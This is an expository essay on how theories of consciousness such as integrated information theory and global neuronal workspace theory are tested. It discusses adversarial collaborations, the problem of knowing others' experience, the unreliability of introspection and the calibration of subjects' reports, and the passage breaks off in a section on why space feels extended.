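# Testing theories of consciousness against one another: adversarial collaborations and the problem of the single certain subject

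## What a theory of consciousness says and what a test of it needs

Consciousness is experience, such as seeing red, feeling pain, hearing a tune, or dreaming of any of these. A state is conscious when there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. Theories of consciousness try to explain how experience relates to the physical workings of a brain or some other system. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites one review that found over 200 distinct approaches, and another in which only 7 percent of the experiments tested more than one theory at a time.

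Theories of consciousness are hard to test because each person directly knows only their own experience and has to infer everyone else's from what other people say and do. Yet a theory must hold up across many people before anyone can sensibly use it to judge whether an unresponsive patient or a newborn is conscious. Some researchers have turned to the adversarial collaboration, a study that proponents of rival theories design together, agreeing beforehand what each theory predicts and what would count against it. The best-known example, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested integrated information theory (IIT) against global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT).

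### Being conscious and being conscious of something

Experimenters have to distinguish the level of consciousness from its contents. The level concerns whether a person is conscious at all. A person who is awake or dreaming vividly is conscious, and a person in a coma or in dreamless sleep is not. The contents are what the person is conscious of at the time, such as a face rather than a house.

A typical laboratory study varies the contents of consciousness while keeping its level constant. For example, a wide-awake volunteer sees a face on some trials and misses it on others. Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, recalls the philosopher John Searle's early objection that changing what a creature is conscious of is different from changing whether it is conscious, so a study of the first may not address the second.

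Reacting to the world is also not enough for experience. Cleeremans and colleagues give the examples of a Venus flytrap and a phone camera, both sensitive to their surroundings, though there is little reason to think that either has experiences.

The philosopher Ned Block also distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what a state feels like, from access consciousness, which is what the state lets a person do, such as report it, remember it or reason from it. Much of the dispute between IIT and GNWT depends on this distinction. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020), a review by two of GNWT's founders and two other scientists, deals only with access. It also cites an earlier suggestion from the same school that the availability of information throughout the brain is what people experience as a conscious state. Proponents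 of IIT think that experience doesn't require this availability. The two camps may therefore not be explaining quite the same thing. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about the field as a whole.

### Why a neural correlate is not yet a theory

In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch called for a search for the neural correlates of consciousness. On the standard definition, a neural correlate is the smallest set of neural processes that together suffice for a particular conscious state. The set must be sufficient, which excludes processes that merely accompany the experience. It must also be the smallest such set, which excludes the retina, because it only supplies signals for seeing, and the areas that control speech, because they are involved only when the subject reports the experience.

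In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a different picture to the other, and the subject's experience flips between the two although the pictures stay the same. Activity in the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, rises when the subject sees the face. Damage there can impair the experience of faces while sparing many other perceptual abilities, and electrical stimulation there can alter how faces look. So the face area comes close to meeting the definition for the experience of seeing a face.

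Mckilliam argues that activity in the brain's face area is not enough for an experience of a face. Nobody thinks that a face area kept alive in a Petri dish would have experiences of faces, and the brain can represent a face without any experience of one. Something must turn the unconscious representation into a conscious one, and researchers disagree about what that is.

A correlate also leaves open how brain and experience relate. The finding about the face area is compatible both with the view that experience is identical with brain activity and with dualism, which holds that the two are distinct. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, argued that science had no evident strategy for telling what merely correlates with an experience from what constitutes it. A catalogue of human correlates also offers little guidance about an octopus, which has no fusiform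 gyrus. A theory has to supply a general rule for determining, from a system's physical state, whether it has experience and what that experience is like.

### Global neuronal workspace theory

GNWT descends from a proposal that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. He drew on computer programs whose many specialised parts share a single "blackboard". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, with a colleague, developed a biological version of Baars's proposal in 1998.

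According to GNWT, when a photograph of a face appears on a screen for a fraction of a second, specialised processors in the visual cortex analyse it in parallel, picking out edges, features and eventually the category "face". All of this happens without consciousness. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, the slides of a lecture at the Collège de France, allows that activity from an unseen stimulus can reach the level of meaning.

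A person becomes conscious of the face only if it enters the workspace, a network of neurons whose long axons connect distant regions in both directions. These neurons are especially dense in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but the network also includes parietal, temporal and cingulate areas. In the simulations that Mashour and colleagues describe, a quick wave of excitation first travels from lower to higher areas. Slower feedback connections then let the higher areas boost the signals that reached them. If the wave is strong enough, the whole loop switches into a self-sustaining state, a transition called ignition. The workspace neurons that code for the face fire together, other workspace neurons fall silent, and the loop broadcasts the face to all the processors it connects. The person can then name the face, remember it, or press a button. Mashour and colleagues see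 the mark of ignition in human recordings, where activity on seen and unseen trials suddenly diverges about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus.

The workspace has room for one content at a time. If a second picture arrives while the first still occupies it, the subject may miss the second, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink. For the same reason, if the subject is not attending to a clear image of a face, the image stays in what Dehaene calls a preconscious state, where it produces strong activity in sensory areas but no ignition. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme suggest instead that the subject already experiences the preconscious face but cannot report it.

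### Integrated information theory

Dehaene and his colleagues ask which operations on information go with experience. The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT, starts with experience instead. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) ask what a physical system would have to be like to have experience. They hold that introspection reveals five properties of every conceivable experience, which they call axioms. They pair each axiom with a requirement on the substrate, the set of units (neurons, for example) that supports the experience.

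| Property of every experience | When the subject sees a face | Requirement on the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | The view exists for the person who has it | The units have causes and effects within their own set |
| Information | It is this view and no other | The set, in its present state, picks out one specific cause and effect |
| Integration | The left and right sides of the face belong to one view | The set does this as a whole, and separate parts could not |
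| Exclusion | The view has a border, and the space behind the head lies outside it | A definite set of units does this, neither fewer nor more |
| Composition | The eyes sit above the mouth, and both sit within the face | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

"Physical" here means only causal power, which an ideal experimenter could tabulate by putting the units into every possible state and recording the probability of each next state.

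Integrated information, or phi, measures how well a set of units meets the integration requirement. It is the amount of causal power over itself that the set loses under the least damaging division, on the principle that a system is no more unified than its weakest link. Suppose unit A drives unit B but B has no effect on A. A division that cuts only the influence of B on A destroys nothing, so the pair has a phi of zero however strongly A drives B. If each drives the other, every division destroys some of the pair's causal power over itself, and phi is above zero.

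The main complex is the set of units with the highest phi. Sets that overlap with it, whether smaller or larger, have no experience of their own. In a human brain, the main complex would be the physical basis of the person's experience. Everything outside it, such as the blood supply and the pathways that move the hand, could influence the experience without being part of it.

IIT takes one more step to get from whether there is experience to what it is like. For each subset of units in the main complex, one works out its causes and effects within the complex and how these overlap with those of other subsets. The result is the cause-effect structure, and its maximum size grows very quickly with the number of units. A complex of *n* on-off units can have up to 2^*n* − 1 such causes and effects and up to 2^(2^*n* − 1) − 1 overlaps among them. Going from three units to five raises the maximum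 from 7 to 31 for causes and effects, and from 127 to more than two billion for overlaps.

Tononi and Boly hold that the experience is identical to this structure. The way the face looks is the structure's form, and the amount of consciousness corresponds to the sum of the phi values of all its pieces, written as capital Phi. The face would be a sub-structure that binds the general concept of a face to one particular arrangement of features, but this part of the theory is unfinished. The accounts worked out so far are of why space feels extended and why time seems to flow.

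On this view, seeing a face requires neither ignition nor broadcast, and neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to the experience along with the active ones. A critic can object that the five properties might not hold of every experience. Even if they do, deriving physical requirements from them takes further principles, such as "what exists is what exists the most", that do not come from introspection.

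Other theories come up in the same experiments. According to recurrent processing theory, feedback among sensory areas is enough for experience, whether or not the subject attends to the stimulus or can report it. According to higher-order theories, the brain's representation of a face is conscious only when the brain also has a representation of that representation. According to predictive processing theories, what a person experiences is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals.

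### Core and implementation

Each theory combines a core with an implementation. The core is a general claim about what consciousness is. In GNWT, consciousness is the global availability of information, and in IIT it is a cause-effect structure. The implementation is a claim about where and how the human brain realises this. In their *Nature* paper, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) judged the cores difficult to test directly and tested the implementations instead. For IIT, this meant testing claims about the posterior cortex, the sensory regions at the back of the brain, and for GNWT, claims about the prefrontal cortex.

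IIT is hard to test partly because of the computation it requires. Finding the main complex would mean comparing the phi of every candidate set of units, using a table of how each joint state leads to the next, and 300 on-off neurons already have more joint states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Proponents therefore reason from anatomy. The posterior cortex has dense, grid-like wiring, whereas much of the prefrontal cortex appears to consist of modules, and the "fault lines" between modules should lower phi. Tononi and Boly present the main complex's posterior location as a conjecture. In tests of GNWT, experimenters cannot observe global availability directly, only activity in places where they expect workspace neurons to be.

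Defenders of either theory can therefore keep its core after a failed prediction. If a subject plainly sees a face and no trace of it turns up in the prefrontal cortex, a defender of GNWT could relocate the workspace to other areas. A defender of IIT could likewise redraw the main complex if its own prediction failed. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged this in advance. They also acknowledged that a successful prediction might not support one theory alone, since the prefrontal cortex also matters in higher-order theories and the visual cortex in recurrent processing theory.

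Failed predictions are harder to explain away for some theories than for others. In his contribution to Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene calls it a common error to equate GNWT with claims about prefrontal areas. But he also writes there that any conscious content should be present in both the prefrontal cortex and related areas, and in 2026 he still listed a complete prefrontal code among the theory's main predictions. A failure to find that code would therefore be hard to dismiss. IIT's posterior conjecture rests on an estimate of phi, which nobody has been able to compute for a real cortex, so if the conjecture failed, that could count against the estimate instead of the theory.

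Some results would test the theories' core claims more directly. Dehaene says that GNWT would be in trouble if people could experience two incompatible contents at the same moment. IIT would face a similar problem if the substrate of consciousness turned out to lack the anatomy or physiology that a maximum of phi requires.

### The parts of a test

To test either theory on the experience of seeing a face, a researcher needs a subject who has that experience. In practice this means a person who can report it, and Tononi and Boly accept that the evidence for IIT must ultimately come from adults who can report their experience.

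The researcher then needs a record of the experience to compare with the brain data. This is usually a report, meaning a word, button press or other deliberate signal by which subjects convey what they experience. Scientists have reasons to trust reports, but a report always leaves out some of the experience. In an example from Ferrante and colleagues, someone looking at the Mona Lisa sees a face in a particular place, recognises whose it is and sees that it is turned to the left, all for as long as they look. If they press a button marked "face", they report only that they see a face.

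The prediction has to follow from the theory, and the researchers have to fix it before they analyse the data. GNWT implies that when a person sees a face, a decoder (a program trained to tell from brain activity what a person was shown) should succeed with recordings from the prefrontal cortex. IIT implies that adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones should not improve the decoder's accuracy. The 2025 team treated IIT's prediction as non-critical. A decoder measures what an outside observer can extract from the brain, whereas IIT concerns what the brain specifies for itself.

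Theories need to be tested against one another because a theory gains little support from a correct prediction that its rivals also made. Most theories imply that some part of the brain will respond differently to a seen face than to an unseen one. But GNWT and IIT make different predictions about a face that stays on the screen for a second or more. Proponents of IIT expect posterior activity to last as long as the experience does, while proponents of GNWT expect a short prefrontal ignition when the face appears and another when it disappears.

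The parties can reach a verdict only if they have a rule for passing and failing and some agreement on how much each prediction matters to its theory. That agreement is as important as the rule because the 2025 results challenged both theories.

Finally, the two theories can be extended to new cases, where they already give opposite answers. Tononi and Boly conclude from IIT's requirements that present-day computers would experience nothing even if they did everything people do. Dehaene, writing in Mudrik and colleagues, holds that machines could in principle have the architecture that underlies conscious processing. The evidence for both positions comes from people, most of whom could say what they saw.

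## The one experience each of us knows directly

When a volunteer in a brain scanner presses the button for "face", the researcher gets a button press and a recording of brain activity, but only the volunteer has the experience. Taken strictly, this seems to mean that each researcher can test a theory of consciousness only on himself or herself.

Suppose the researcher is Anna and the volunteer is Ben. The argument runs as follows:

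1. Anna knows directly only that she herself is conscious.
2. To test a theory, she has to compare the experience it predicts with an experience that someone actually has.
3. She can therefore make the comparison directly only in her own case.
4. Everything she learns from Ben, or from any other volunteer, rests on the assumption that he resembles her and reports truly.

The first step goes back to Descartes. Tononi and Koch (2014) restate it in *Consciousness*, writing that a person can be completely sure only of their own present consciousness and that everything else is conjecture. This includes the person's own body, dogs, trees and stars as well as other people, so the first step does not single out other minds for doubt. Anna infers that the scanner exists as well as that Ben has experiences, but her colleagues can look at the scanner, whereas none of them can look at Ben's experience.

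The second step needs a correction, because nobody in a standard experiment compares the predicted experience with the experience itself. Kleiner and Hoel (2020) describe the procedure formally in *Falsification and consciousness*. Experimenters predict an experience from the theory and data on the subject's brain, then infer an experience from the subject's report or behaviour. A mismatch between the two counts against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel argue that this arrangement endangers many theories at once.

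Much the same is true when Anna is the subject. She has a kind of access to her own experience that she doesn't have to Ben's, but she still has to remember it while describing it in terms that match the prediction. David Gamez's *The Measurement of Consciousness* asks readers to describe their consciousness at the moment a clock reaches 23:00:00. By the time they say the first word, their consciousness has changed to include it. So the third step is right that Anna's own case is special, but the word "directly" overstates her access to it.

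### The inference to other people

The fourth step contains two assumptions. One is that Ben has experiences at all, and the other is that his reports correspond to them.

People usually judge whether others are conscious without thinking about it. Tononi and Koch observe that people attribute consciousness to anyone who can describe their own feelings, or who looks and acts roughly as they do. Words alone are weak evidence. Gamez prints a 13-line computer program that answers "Yes" when somebody types "Are you conscious?", and also when asked if it is a kitten. Behaviour can mislead too, since a sleepwalker may walk and talk while experiencing little or nothing, and a dreamer may lie still while having a vivid experience.

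The case for Ben's consciousness therefore also draws on his biology and origin. He and Anna belong to the same species, and his brain has the same regions and kinds of cells as hers and grew in the same way. In Anna, a brain of this sort goes with experiences and talk about them.

The standard objection is that Anna is generalising from a single case. A single case is a poor guide to the colour of cars, but one dissected heart tells an anatomist a good deal about other human hearts, because the same process of development built them all. If Anna supposed that only her brain came with experience, she would have to assume a difference that doesn't show up in anatomy or behaviour, and explain why Ben talks about pains and colours just as she does. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (Schwitzgebel 2008) relies on a similar thought about human variety, that livers may vary in size but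 none is made of rubber.

This inference supports the claim that Ben has experiences better than it supports any claim about what they are like. Philosophers have long discussed the possibility of inverted colours. Ben might have learned the word "red" for an experience that Anna would call turquoise, and they would still agree on which things are red. Some differences between minds also seem to be real. Most people say they have something like a faint visual experience when they picture their house, and a minority say they have none.

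Assuming that Ben is conscious is fairly harmless when testing GNWT against IIT. As a healthy adult, he has both the long-range prefrontal neurons central to GNWT and the grid-like posterior cortex central to IIT, so the assumption favours neither theory. Assuming that an animal or a machine is conscious would not be neutral, because the theories differ on which similarities to humans matter.

### Repeating the test on oneself

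Each of us can examine only our own experience. Tononi and Boly rely on this when they say that people can verify IIT's axioms on themselves through introspection, and they speak of establishing the theory's validity "in ourselves" before extending it to others.

In principle, people could run an entire test in this way. Gamez describes how in *Predictions and Deductions about Consciousness*. Instruments record the state of Anna's brain, and researchers use the theory to turn the recording into a formal description of the experience she should be having. They then turn her report into a second description in the same format and compare the two. Gamez suggests that Anna could make the comparison herself. Engineers would convert the predicted description into a virtual reality scene, and she would enter it and judge whether it resembled the experience she remembered having during the recording.

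If this worked, any sceptic could repeat it. A theory that failed on Anna would be refuted as far as she was concerned, whatever results other people reported.

Nobody can run this test yet, because nobody can calculate a complete description of an experience for a real brain, even with IIT. The test also relies on memory, which Gamez himself describes as washed-out and easily contaminated by what came just before or after. Using a virtual scene further assumes that a given display will produce the predicted experience in Anna.

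Even a perfect version would leave the fourth step in place. When Ben tells Anna that the theory passed in his case, she gains only another report. If ten thousand people ran the test, each would have one comparison of their own and 9,999 pieces of testimony. Testimony from so many people with no motive to lie would be strong evidence, but of the kind that experimenters already use.

### Assuming that some subjects are conscious

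Gamez's main proposal in *The measurement of consciousness* (2014) is to stop looking for a proof and write down the assumptions. The paper defines a platinum standard system as a physical system that researchers assume is associated with consciousness some or all of the time. The name refers to the platinum-iridium bar that served as the first working definition of the metre. People measured other objects against the bar, directly or indirectly, but could not check the bar's own length because it was one metre by definition.

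For now Gamez admits one kind of system to this class, the normally functioning adult human brain. By "normally functioning" he means that a doctor would certify it as such and that it contains no unusual chemicals that might affect how it works. He adds three assumptions about such brains, the first two of which apply only during experiments on consciousness:

- The subject's reports vary with the subject's experience to some degree.
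- The subject could report every conscious state, and every aspect of it, even if the experimenter never asks.
- Two physically identical brains have indistinguishable experiences.

The findings of consciousness science are then true given these assumptions. Researchers can test theories only on platinum standard systems, because those are the only systems whose reports they have agreed to believe. Gamez calls what a theory implies about a bat or a patient in a coma a "deduction" rather than a "prediction", since nobody can check it.

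A button press conveys so little that the second assumption may look absurd. Gamez answers this objection by returning the subject to the same state repeatedly and asking a different question each time. The subject fixes their eyes on a cross, and a picture replaces it for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for the subject to become conscious of the picture but too short for them to move their eyes around it. The subject then answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether there was a small red square at the lower left. After many rounds, the experimenter has a detailed description of one brief visual experience, though Gamez concedes that nobody can put a person into exactly the same state twice.

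The comparison with the metre is imperfect because the bar was a metre long by definition, whereas whether Ben feels anything is a matter of fact. The assumption that he does could therefore be false, and the reasons for accepting it come from his biology and behaviour. The third assumption covers only identical brains, and Anna's and Ben's are merely similar. To conclude that their experiences are similar, Gamez must also assume that small physical differences do not make large differences to experience.

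The second assumption makes it harder to test theories fairly, a more serious difficulty, because it favors some theories over others. If Block and Lamme are right that people experience some faces they cannot report, an experimenter who assumes that all experience is reportable will classify those trials as unconscious, and will therefore find that consciousness accompanies whatever makes reports possible. Gamez accepts much of this limitation. He says that unmeasurable experience, if present during these experiments, is incompatible with the study of correlates, and that his framework excludes panpsychism, the view that all matter has some experience. In a published commentary, Rosseinsky asks whether the framework lets researchers discriminate between theories as the field requires. It probably does for predictions about a face that the subject plainly sees, but for an unattended face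 it assumes part of the answer.

### Private evidence and public science

A critic might object that none of this is science, because scientific evidence has to come from methods that different investigators can use with the same result. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, calls this the publicity requirement. It appears to rule out introspection, since each person can attend only to their own experience. Yet cognitive scientists regularly rely on their subjects' introspective reports. Goldman concludes that they should keep doing so and that the requirement should be dropped. He also rejects a weaker version, under which a method supplies evidence only if investigators can publicly confirm that it is reliable.

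In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini keeps the requirement that scientific methods be public and argues that research on experience can meet it. He holds that the scientist's method begins only after the subject has reported. If Anna studies Ben's experience, her data are his words, which any colleague can record and analyse. Piccinini says the same of descriptive experience sampling, a technique in which a beeper goes off at random moments and people note what they were experiencing just before.

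Goldman and Piccinini disagree about what the evidence is. Goldman counted the private event that Ben introspects as a datum, while Piccinini, in *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, complains that writers fail to separate the report from the event reported. Piccinini's version makes the data respectable, but Anna must still infer Ben's experience from his words, now when she interprets the data instead of when she collects them.

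Mckilliam (2025) points out in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that the privacy of experience does not prevent replication. Researchers who have killed a sample of virus with a new drug cannot repeat the procedure on that sample, so they use another one. Similarly, an experimenter can repeat a study of one person on another, provided the two do not differ in a relevant way. Disagreements between subjects are harder to resolve. Two swimmers who disagree about the temperature of a pool can both test the water again, but two people who disagree about what it is like to picture a house cannot look into the same mind, and both may be right.

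### Being certain of experience and being right about it

So far we have treated Anna's own experience as the case she can be sure of. But Schwitzgebel argues that people make gross mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect on it calmly and at length.

Schwitzgebel does not dispute every kind of certainty. The thought "I'm thinking" is true whenever anyone has it, but "I'm speaking" is also true whenever anyone says it aloud. He concludes that this kind of infallibility is trivial and has nothing to do with skill at observing one's own mind. He allows that people may know infallibly that they are conscious, since it is hard to see how anyone could reach that judgement without being conscious. The first step of the argument requires only this. To test a theory, however, Anna needs to know whether she saw a face, how clearly, and for how long.

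Schwitzgebel's best-developed example concerns vision. Most people he asks say that they see a fairly wide area sharply at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of the desk in front of them. But the eye picks up fine detail only within one or two degrees of the centre of gaze, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Schwitzgebel borrows a demonstration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a person draws a playing card without looking at it, holds it at arm's length out of view, and slowly brings it inwards while looking straight ahead. People are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to come before they can tell a jack from a queen.

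The card measures what people can do, but their experience might still be sharper than their eyesight, because the brain could fill in detail from memory. So Schwitzgebel also asks people to let their eyes move normally while they attend to the parts of a book cover that they are not looking at. Most who try this decide that clarity falls off within a few degrees and that their first answer was wrong. He suspects that they had looked at the stapler, then at the pen, and concluded that both were clear at the same time. His argument holds even if their first answer was right, because careful introspection would then have misled them into changing it.

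Experts do no better at describing their own experience. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond mental images and feelings. At the end, 17 said it does and eight said it does not. Schwitzgebel writes that when his wife tells him he is angry about doing the dishes again, he looks inward and finds no anger, but she usually turns out to be right.

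If everyone's descriptions were correct, people's experiences would differ as much as their descriptions do. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe because people's eyes, brains and behaviour are so alike. Alternatively, introspection may change the experience, so that people who look for sharpness create it. They would then be right about the experience they are inspecting but know little about their experience the rest of the time.

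In *On the unreliability of introspection*, the philosopher Declan Smithies (2013) accepts that people are prone to error about their own experience, but denies that this has the consequences Schwitzgebel claims for a broadly Cartesian view of knowledge. Schwitzgebel grants that it is hard to be wrong about the experience of looking straight at a bright red object in good light, or about a vivid pain. Asking people whether they saw a face in a large picture in the middle of the screen is much closer to these cases than to the question about peripheral clarity.

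The difficulty is greater for IIT, whose axioms also rest on introspection. Tononi and Boly conclude that every experience is immensely rich, even one of pure darkness and silence, and they reject the common view among psychologists that people experience much less than they think. They hold that their axioms are safe because nobody can conceive of an experience that violates them. But if 25 specialists cannot agree on whether thinking feels like anything, it is unclear how well people can judge what every conceivable experience must be like.

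### Checking reports against other measures

If reports can be wrong, researchers need a way to detect the errors and correct for them. In other fields this is called calibration.

Mckilliam notes that a subject who presses the wrong button by accident is as likely to err in one direction as the other, so experimenters can average out these errors over many trials. Differences in how people use words are harder to deal with, because they recur on every trial and the subjects do not notice them. One person may report a "brief glimpse" where another would report "no experience". Michel, in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, raises this kind of worry about the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which subjects rate how clearly they saw something. Researchers using the scale have to know that the ratings measure what they are meant to measure.

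Caution is another source of error. In daily life, one can usually find out what somebody sees by asking. But laboratory images are often so brief or faint that, as Michel, in *The Old and New Criterion Problems*, describes, subjects are left wondering what they saw. They then have to decide how sure they must be before they say "seen". Signal detection theory separates this decision from the ability to tell stimuli apart. The measure of that ability is

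*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose Anna says "face" on 84 percent of the trials that contain a face and on 16 percent of those that do not. Her *d*′ is about 2. Ben, who is more cautious, says "face" on 50 percent of the first kind and about 2 percent of the second. His *d*′ is also about 2, although he reports far fewer faces.

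When experimenters sort brain recordings into "seen" and "unseen" according to what subjects say, part of the apparent difference between conscious and unconscious processing may come from how willing people are to say "seen". In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort and colleagues found in simulations that neural effects look larger when subjects are cautious about saying "seen" than when they say it readily. In two experiments with EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, they found that subjects' level of caution changed how well a decoder performed.

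Sceptics doubt that researchers can ever calibrate reports of experience. Checking an instrument usually requires another instrument that measures the same thing, and Michel's *Calibration in Consciousness Science* quotes the philosopher Maja Spener's observation that subjective measures do not seem open to such independent validation. It also quotes Goldman, who asked how anyone could show that a brain signal tracks consciousness without relying on verbal reports. The alternative is to model how introspection works and correct for its known faults. Schwitzgebel, who calls introspection "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti", thinks it involves many processes that shift from case to case, which would make such a model very hard to build. Spener is less pessimistic than some other sceptics, and holds that researchers can identify conditions in which introspective judgements tend to be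 reliable.

Michel answers with the history of the thermometer. Early investigators checked their first instruments against their own sensations of hot and cold, although they knew that these sensations were often wrong. The readings agreed with sensation in ordinary cases, so people gained some trust in the instruments. But if a person puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to the same lukewarm bucket, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. It cannot be both, so sensation must be wrong, whereas a thermometer gives a single reading. In this way people came to trust thermometers more than the sensations they had first used to check them.

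For consciousness, Michel proposes checking two imperfect measures against each other. One is *d*′, which he supports with the principle that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. The other is the subject's own report of "seen" or "guessed", which he supports with the principle that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. When people see well and say so, the measures support each other. When the measures disagree, one of the principles may give a reason to prefer one measure. In blindsight, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can identify objects better than chance while insisting that they see nothing. Michel takes this as a sign that *d*′ is a poor guide in their case. He claims only that calibration is possible, not that anyone has achieved it.

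Mckilliam agrees with the conclusion but thinks the thermometer story leaves out the main difficulty. In the bucket, one sensation contradicts another, but blindsight patients do not contradict themselves. Some philosophers nevertheless think these patients have degraded conscious vision that they fail to acknowledge. To overrule the patients, researchers would have to rely on a measure they first trusted because it agreed with people's reports. They might also choose whichever measure suits their favourite theory.

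His own proposal is to look for a whole cluster of effects that go along with reports, and to ask what would best explain the cluster. He works this through for mental imagery. A standard questionnaire asks people to imagine scenes and rate each one from 1, for no image at all, to 5, for an image as vivid as normal vision. People who say that they have no imagery, a condition called aphantasia, typically score below 20 out of 80. If this were only a habit of speech, nothing else about them need differ. But researchers have found several physiological differences:

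- In binocular rivalry, most people who have just imagined a green grid become more likely to see the green grid first. People who report no imagery show almost none of this effect.
- When they read frightening stories, their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rises less than other people's. When they look at frightening pictures, it rises about as much.
- Other people's pupils respond to the brightness of an object they imagine. Theirs do not, although they respond normally to a real one.

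The evidence is mixed. In one study, people with weak imagery took longer to rotate a shape in their heads the further it had to turn, as people usually do. But the subjects had imagery scores below 32, so some may have had a little imagery.

A researcher could use such a cluster to challenge a report. If Anna said that her images were vivid but showed none of the three effects, and nobody could find a fault in the experiments, the most likely explanation would be that she was mistaken about her own experience. The reverse case, in which Ben denied having any imagery but showed all three effects, would be harder to interpret. He might have imagery that he fails to notice, or his brain might process images without any experience. There is some evidence that the second can happen, since people who try not to picture a red apple show the same effect in binocular rivalry as those who do picture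 one. Mckilliam answers that if unconscious imagery explains Ben's case, then Ben belongs to a third group, separate from people with aphantasia and people with ordinary imagery, and researchers should be able to find other ways in which this group differs.

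## Explaining known facts and predicting new ones in human subjects

Once researchers have reports they trust, they can use them to test a theory in two ways. They can check whether the theory explains known facts, such as our loss of consciousness in dreamless sleep. They can also use the theory to predict something nobody has observed, and then run the experiment.

Successfully predicting a new fact usually counts for more than explaining a known one. A theorist who already knows the facts can keep adjusting a theory until it fits them, so a good fit is unsurprising even if the theory is false. When Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, it fitted the known elements because he had designed it to. In 1871 he described an undiscovered element that belonged in the gap below aluminium. Nobody had measured its properties, so he could not have adjusted the table to fit them. Four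 years later a French chemist discovered gallium, and its properties were close to those Mendeleev had described.

The order of events is only a rough guide to the strength of evidence, however. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows when Einstein calculated the right amount from general relativity in 1915. This was still strong evidence for his theory, because he could not adjust its equations to fit the known amount. A result supports a theory more strongly if the theory could not easily have accommodated the opposite result. With IIT and GNWT, it also matters whether the rival theory explains the same result equally well.

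### The cerebellum and dreamless sleep

Proponents of IIT have to validate it first in people who can report their experiences. The IIT Wiki, an online guide to the theory, calls the human brain "the one indisputable substrate of consciousness", so they start with well-known facts about it.

One of these concerns the cerebellum, which sits beneath the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement. It has four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet widespread damage to it does not affect consciousness directly, whereas widespread damage to the posterior cortex can. Tononi and Boly attribute this difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small zones that work largely independently, and signals pass through them in one direction. A system in which no signals flow back has a phi of zero, so the cerebellum cannot form one large complex. In the posterior cortex, neurons exchange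 signals with their neighbours in grid-like sheets and with the areas above and below them in the sensory hierarchy, which should produce a high phi.

Wiring cannot explain why people can lose consciousness altogether in slow-wave sleep, because the cortex has much the same wiring at night as during the day. The cortex also remains active. Tononi and Boly point to a change in how the neurons behave. In slow-wave sleep, a neuron that becomes active soon falls silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds, whatever activated it. Most inputs therefore have the same result, so the neurons can no longer specify one effect rather than another, and phi collapses.

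Experiments on patients with epilepsy support part of this account. In awake patients, an electrical pulse to the cortex set off a chain of activity whose timing stayed locked to the pulse. In slow-wave sleep, the same pulse produced a stereotyped wave followed by silence. When activity resumed, its timing was unrelated to the pulse. Tononi and Boly suggest that some seizures cause loss of consciousness for a similar reason, since during violent bursts of firing most inputs make no difference to what the neurons do next.

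These explanations address a puzzle, since neither the number of neurons nor the amount of activity determines whether a person is conscious. But IIT's developers knew about the cerebellum and sleep when they formulated the theory, and a defender of GNWT can explain the same facts. The cerebellum's independent zones are poorly suited to broadcasting anything to the whole brain, and silent periods that interrupt a chain of activity should also prevent ignition.

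### Why space feels extended

Tononi and his colleagues have also tried to explain what experience is like. They began with space because people can examine it by introspection more easily than they can examine colour or pain. The argument, which Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, first set out, goes as follows:

1. Set aside everything that fills space. The sky feels extended whether it is blue or black, and whether or not it contains stars.
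2. Pay attention to parts of what remains. You can pick out any region, large or small, here or there. Haun and Tononi call these regions "spots".
3. Notice how spots relate to one another. Every spot overlaps itself. A spot can include a smaller one or lie within a larger one. Two spots can overlap in part, in which case they are connected, and two connected spots fuse to form another spot. Other features of space follow from these relations. The distance between two spots, for example, corresponds to the smallest spot that connects with both.
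4. Ask what sort of substrate would have a cause-effect structure with the same relations. Tononi and Boly's answer is a grid of units that interact with their neighbours.

In a much simplified version of the argument, five neurons sit in a row, each exchanging signals with its neighbours, and every stretch of adjacent neurons has causes and effects as a group. The group of neurons 2 and 3 overlaps the group of neurons 3 and 4, and both lie within the group of neurons 2 to 4. Neurons 1 and 5 have no neighbour in common and do not form a group of their own. The groups therefore overlap, include one another and fuse in the same way as spots do.

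Most areas of the posterior cortex have a grid-like layout, including the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Damage to part of such an area removes experience of the matching part of the visual field, and electrical stimulation produces sensations in matching positions.

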